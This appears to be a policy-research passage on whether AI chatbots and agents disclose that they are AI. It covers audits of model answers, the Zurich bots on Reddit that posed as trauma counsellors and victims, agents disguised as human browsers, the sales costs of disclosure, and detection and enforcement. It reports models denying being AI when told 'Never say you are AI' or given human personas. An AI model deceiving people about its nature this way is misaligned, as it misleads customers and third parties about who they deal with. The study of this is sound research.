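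Before the main experiment, the researchers should run a small pilot without a notice and ask people who they think wrote the replies. If 98 percent say an AI, as in Britain, the setting is useless for testing a rule meant to correct false beliefs. Text messages or email might work better than a chat window if fewer people recognise the AI there.

The researchers then have to choose an outcome to measure. They can ask people what they believe about the author to test whether the notice informed them, ask their opinion of the apartment to test whether the notice made the AI less persuasive, or record whether they book a viewing to test whether it changed what they did. This choice greatly affects the number of people needed. The table gives that number for comparing two groups, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

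| Outcome | Supposed effect of the notice | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that an AI wrote the replies | Rises from 60% to 90% | About 30 |
| Rating of the apartment | Falls by 0.15 standard deviations | About 700 |
| Books a viewing | Falls from 20% to 17% | About 2,600 |

The middle figure comes from a short calculation. With *n* people in each group, chance makes the gap between the two averages vary by a typical amount, the standard error, of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A gap counts as significant at the 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.15 equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

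*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 697

A test with 100 people in each group would usually miss an effect of this size, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the effect is absent. To show that any effect is smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, as in the British equivalence test, researchers would need about 760 people per group if the true effect is zero.

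Measuring opinions before the conversation as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed. When planning their study, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that people's starting attitudes would explain 45 percent of the variation in their later ones. That leaves 55 percent as noise, which lowers the requirement from about 700 participants per group to about 385. They had around 500. This method doesn't work for an apartment participants haven't heard of yet, because they have no earlier opinion to measure.

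All these figures describe the average effect on everyone, including people who already knew they were dealing with an AI. Suppose the notice lowers the apartment's rating by 0.15 standard deviations, but only among the 40 percent who had thought they were texting a person. The average effect is then 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 4,400 people per group. If only 2 percent had been mistaken, it would take about 1.7 million per group.

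Researchers can't avoid this by studying only the people who were mistaken. Asking people beforehand whether they are texting a person would make them suspicious, and asking afterwards is too late for anyone who has seen the notice. It is much easier to find a setting where most people are already wrong.

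## Field evidence on AI disclosure: practice, incentives and detection

When someone asks an AI model plainly whether it is an AI, and nobody has given it a role to play, it usually answers yes. The company that deploys the model can change that answer with one sentence of instructions. Whether customers learn that they are talking to an AI therefore depends largely on what the company gains by hiding it and how likely the company is to get caught.

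### What models answer when asked

Three audits have tested whether models disclose that they are AI. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 17 text models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure, and then asked them directly whether they were AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) gave 16 openly available models the biography of a human professional, such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, told three models to keep up a human persona and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times.

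| Audit | Models | Instructions | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest* | 17 text models, up to early 2026 | A role, nothing about disclosure | 8% to 92%, depending on the model |
| *RealityTest* | The three best text and three best speech models | "Never say you are AI." | 3% to 27% |
| Diep | 16 open models, 2023 to 2025 | No role, or "AI assistant" | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Diep | The same 16 | A human professional's biography | 36.2% on average |
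| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 (2024 and 2025) | Keep up a human persona | 0% of 300 |

These figures cover models up to early 2026, and companies have since moved to newer ones. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, disclosed that it was an AI in 13 percent of its replies, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so in 86 percent. But newer models do not always disclose more. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed in 92 percent of its replies, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 in 66 percent. Rates for six speech models, which might be used to answer phone calls, ranged from 10 to 57 percent.

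Instructions affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was AI close to 90 percent of the time when it had no role to play, but less than 5 percent when told never to say so. A business that wants its chatbot to pass as human can use instructions rather than look for an unusually dishonest model.

Instructions can also increase disclosure. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's biography, disclosure rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent. "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2 percent, so the instruction apparently has to mention the model's nature to have much effect. Even with the first instruction, a third of the replies disclosed nothing, so companies have good reason to put a fixed label on the screen rather than rely on the model's answers.

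A fixed label also reaches people who never ask. In *RealityTest*, 784 people in 49 countries read or heard part of a conversation and said what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31 percent asked outright. Others asked whether the speaker was married or suggested a video call, and 37 percent did not really probe. People were less direct in the dating scenarios, probably because the question would offend a real match.

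These results are relevant to Utah's law, which requires most sellers to disclose only after a clear request. If only a direct question produced a disclosure, about 28 percent of these people would have learned the truth from Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.309 × 0.92) and 4 percent from GPT-4o (0.309 × 0.13). Ordinary customers would probably learn it less often, since nobody has told them to find out.

### What companies document and what customers notice

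AI agents that browse, buy and send messages for their users also deal with people who never chose to use them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found no sign that 21 of the agents tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves even if their developers haven't documented it. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four offered substantive comments.

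Platforms that let businesses build their own AI agents generally leave disclosure to those businesses. If a bakery's agent emails a flour mill as "Sam from purchasing", the mill may learn that Sam is an AI only if the bakery added a notice.

Some agents are built to pass as human users. Six of the 30 present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and the developer of another, Browser Use, advertises that it browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because the company's shopping and browsing agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity has defended its agents' access to websites by arguing that they work "just like a human assistant", but a human assistant who phones a supplier normally says who they are calling for.

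Customers may also miss the notices that companies give. In *Your customers don't hate AI — they hate you lying about it*, a survey by Twilio, which sells customer messaging software, 81 percent of brands said they disclosed their use of AI, but only 22 percent of consumers said that brands did. The two groups were not describing the same conversations, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies break the law. But Twilio's explanations are believable. A customer may scroll past the welcome message that contained the notice, or the notice may appear on the website but not in text messages. Readers of paid articles missed labels in similar ways. In *RealityTest*'s survey of 503 British adults, 63 percent recalled having been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service.

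### The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there for several months. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. Some posed as people whose personal history gave the argument weight, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data, and after the outcry they decided not to publish.

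The researchers reported in their draft that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. That comparison provides little evidence about disclosure, because no group in the experiment saw an AI label, but the case is more informative about detection. According to the draft, no user had suggested that an AI might be writing the comments, although the forum's regulars routinely scrutinize arguments. Reddit said that it had detected many of the accounts itself, but the public found out only because the people running them admitted it.

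An identity notice would have had more effect here than in most persuasion experiments, because it would have revealed that there was no trauma counsellor and that the claimed experience was therefore worthless as evidence.

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) describes a field study in which other researchers also left out the notice, and participants did not know that an AI was interviewing them. More of them completed the survey, and the researchers plan a second study of how disclosure would change the completion rate.

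### What disclosure costs a seller

The best-known estimate of how much disclosure reduces sales comes from calls made before modern language models existed. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly scripted loan renewal offer by phone from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

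The same software made the calls with and without disclosure, so the loss came from customers' reactions rather than worse selling. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, hung up sooner and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller among people with experience of AI and when the disclosure came later. The EU requires disclosure by the first interaction, but most American laws don't fix the timing, so a company can delay the notice until it loses fewer sales.

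A later trial found a much smaller loss. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes the trial, run with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. An automated dispatcher called 11,000 drivers, and disclosing at the start that it was a chatbot made them about 11 percent less likely to respond. Adding "ums" and interjections to its speech made drivers more likely to respond and to show interest in an order, and the calls still went better with both the disclosure and these additions.

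The 80 percent and 11 percent drops don't show that the effect of disclosure shrank over seven years, because one trial measured purchases and the other measured responses. A driver looking for work also has more reason to stay on the line than someone hearing a sales pitch. The journal's manuscript number for the trucking study dates from 2022, so the calls probably used older technology than the publication date suggests.

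The most recent evidence comes from *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which tested a sales agent on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum's company made the agent and so had an interest in the result. The agent introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant". On the 20 sites with human sales staff, 11.26 percent of visitors who chatted with the agent then bought or booked something, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with a person. On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, visitors who were offered the agent brought in 10 percent more revenue than those who were not.

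The trial had no undisclosed version of the agent, so it can't measure the cost of disclosing. It does make a loss as large as the one in 2019 hard to believe. If the notice had cut purchases by 79.7 percent, the same agent without a notice would have sold to more than half of the people it chatted with:

11.26 ÷ (1 − 0.797) ≈ 55.5 percent

That would be five times the human staff's rate. A smaller loss is still possible, because the comparison with human staff includes only people who started a chat. People who dislike dealing with AI may have seen the introduction and not started one.

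Labels on AI-written text may also reduce sales. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Lee studied 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website and varied whether summaries of customer reviews carried an AI label, a human label or none. The study did not test an AI agent identifying itself. Researchers at the University of Cologne have registered a more relevant trial, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), which compares ways for an AI to introduce itself at the start of a customer service call.

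Disclosure probably still hurts some sellers, and how much seems to depend on whether the customer wanted the conversation. The evidence lacks a field trial in which the same modern AI sales agent identifies itself to some customers and not to others.

### When hiding the AI pays

A company that cares only about money will hide its AI when the gain from hiding exceeds the expected penalty:

gain > probability of detection × penalty

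California's AB 1609 sets the penalty at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The final text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, does not specify what counts as one violation, which greatly affects the total penalty.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot talks to 100,000 Californian customers a year, and a notice that it is an AI cuts the share who buy something from 10 percent to 9 percent. That drop of a tenth is similar in size to the loss of responses in the trucking trial. If each sale brings in $20 of profit, hiding the AI is worth $20,000 a year (1,000 sales × $20).

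| What counts as a violation | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed to make hiding unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | $5,000 | None is high enough |
| Each of ten conversations a prosecutor can prove | $95,000 | 21% |
| Each of the 100,000 conversations | $999,995,000 | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |

If the chatbot counts as a single violation, the retailer makes $15,000 even if it is certain to be fined. If it continued and paid $10,000 the next year, it would still make money. If each conversation counts as a separate violation, almost any chance of detection is enough to deter it. But the maximum penalty would then be about twice the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and a court is unlikely to impose a penalty close to that. The retailer's lawyers would have to guess at a figure between the single fine and the maximum.

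The result also depends on how much customers mind the notice. If it cut sales as much as in the 2019 experiment, from 10 percent to about 2 percent, hiding the AI would be worth about $159,000, and a $95,000 penalty would not deter the retailer even if detection were certain. If customers did not mind, the retailer would gain nothing by hiding the AI and might leave out the notice only through carelessness.

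The calculation leaves out some deterrents to hiding, such as bad publicity and legal fees. AB 1609 also leaves other laws in force, so a prosecutor might use California's unfair competition law to get a court order against the chatbot. Even so, a legislature could remove most of the uncertainty in one line, for example by counting one violation for each customer who should have received a notice but did not, with a cap tied to revenue.

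### Ways to find a missing notice

A regulator can check a company's own chatbot with a test conversation, a method that has no counterpart in payola cases. One conversation is enough to show that a permanent label is missing, but testing whether the chatbot answers truthfully takes repeated questions. If it correctly identifies itself as an AI nine times out of ten, the chance that *n* questions all get a truthful answer is 0.9ⁿ, so an investigator needs 29 questions to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false or evasive reply.

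Investigators also need to vary how they word their questions. In *RealityTest*, question wording explained 26 percent of the differences in text models' answers, more than the 18 percent explained by the choice of model. Investigators should test the chatbot that customers use, because the developer's version of the same model may have different instructions.

Complaints play the same role in both areas of law, but they work less well when the deception succeeds, because a customer who believes that "Sam" is a person won't know to complain. They are more useful for showing regulators which companies to test. Someone must also have a reason to pursue a complaint. Companion chatbot users who sue under SB 243 can recover their lawyers' fees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, whereas only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609.

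Insiders can report what customers can't see. An anonymous complaint started the Sinclair case, and an engineer who had seen an instruction telling a chatbot to deny being an AI could also file one. Fewer people may be able to come forward than in payola cases, because a company can hide that its own chatbot is an AI without outside help. But if the company rents the chatbot from a vendor, the vendor's staff may also know.

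The closest counterpart to payment records is a company's own data. A chatbot's *system prompt*, the company's standing instructions to it, could be as damaging as the record companies' price sheets. The line "Never say you are AI" would be good evidence of the intent to mislead that SB 1001 requires. Saved conversations could show how many customers received no notice. They could also clear a company, or show that a notice its managers thought customers were seeing never reached them. But AB 1609 does not require companies to save conversations, whereas American stations must keep records of the inquiries they make when they lease airtime.

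None of this helps much with an anonymous account on a social network, where the regulator doesn't know which company to ask. Software that looks for bot-like behaviour can search millions of accounts, but it will also wrongly flag some humans. Suppose a network has a million accounts, of which 50,000 are bots, and the software catches 90 percent of the bots while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the humans. It will flag 45,000 bots and 19,000 humans, so about three in ten flagged accounts will belong to humans. Lamo and Calo worried about the anonymity of these people. A flag can justify a closer look, but it is not enough for a fine or a public label. Chart services had a similar problem with payola, since an unusual number of plays might reflect a bribe or a popular song.

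Agents could instead prove what they are. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites. Each request carries a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The website checks the code against a public key that OpenAI has published, so it can be confident that the request came from ChatGPT Agent.

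Like the foreign agents' register, the system covers only those who take part, so an unsigned request may still come from an agent. A signature also identifies the product but not the customer it is working for, so the bakery's flour supplier would still not know who would pay. Software reads the signature, so a person dealing with the agent would also need a visible notice.

### Enforcement so far

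SB 1001 has been in force since July 2019, and no prosecutor appears to have brought a public case under it. There also seem to be no public cases over the AI notices required by SB 243 or the laws in Utah, Maine and New York. By early December 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act had applied for only four months, and no fine had been reported. AB 1609 should take effect in January 2027. The absence of cases is weak evidence of compliance, since agencies may not have looked for violations or may have settled complaints quietly.

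California's first bot law gave prosecutors few means of enforcing it. It names no penalty, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), a law firm's analysis, expected prosecutors to use the unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It also predicted that the need to prove intent would make cases difficult. A legislative committee estimated enforcement costs in the tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL (2019), a lawyers' journal, took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year. AB 410 would have given prosecutors express power to sue, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, but the bill stalled in 2025.

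State attorneys general have acted against AI companies mainly under older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising rules (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026). Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). California sued in November over OpenAI's safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

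Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character Technologies, over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist, is the case closest to an identity rule. Licensing law covers this conduct without an AI statute, because falsely claiming a licence is an offence whoever does it. According to the law firm Dechert, the company's defence is partly that users who have been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. If courts accept that argument, a notice could protect the company more than the user. A bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would close off this defence for the chatbots it covers, because operators could not escape liability by telling people they are talking to a machine.
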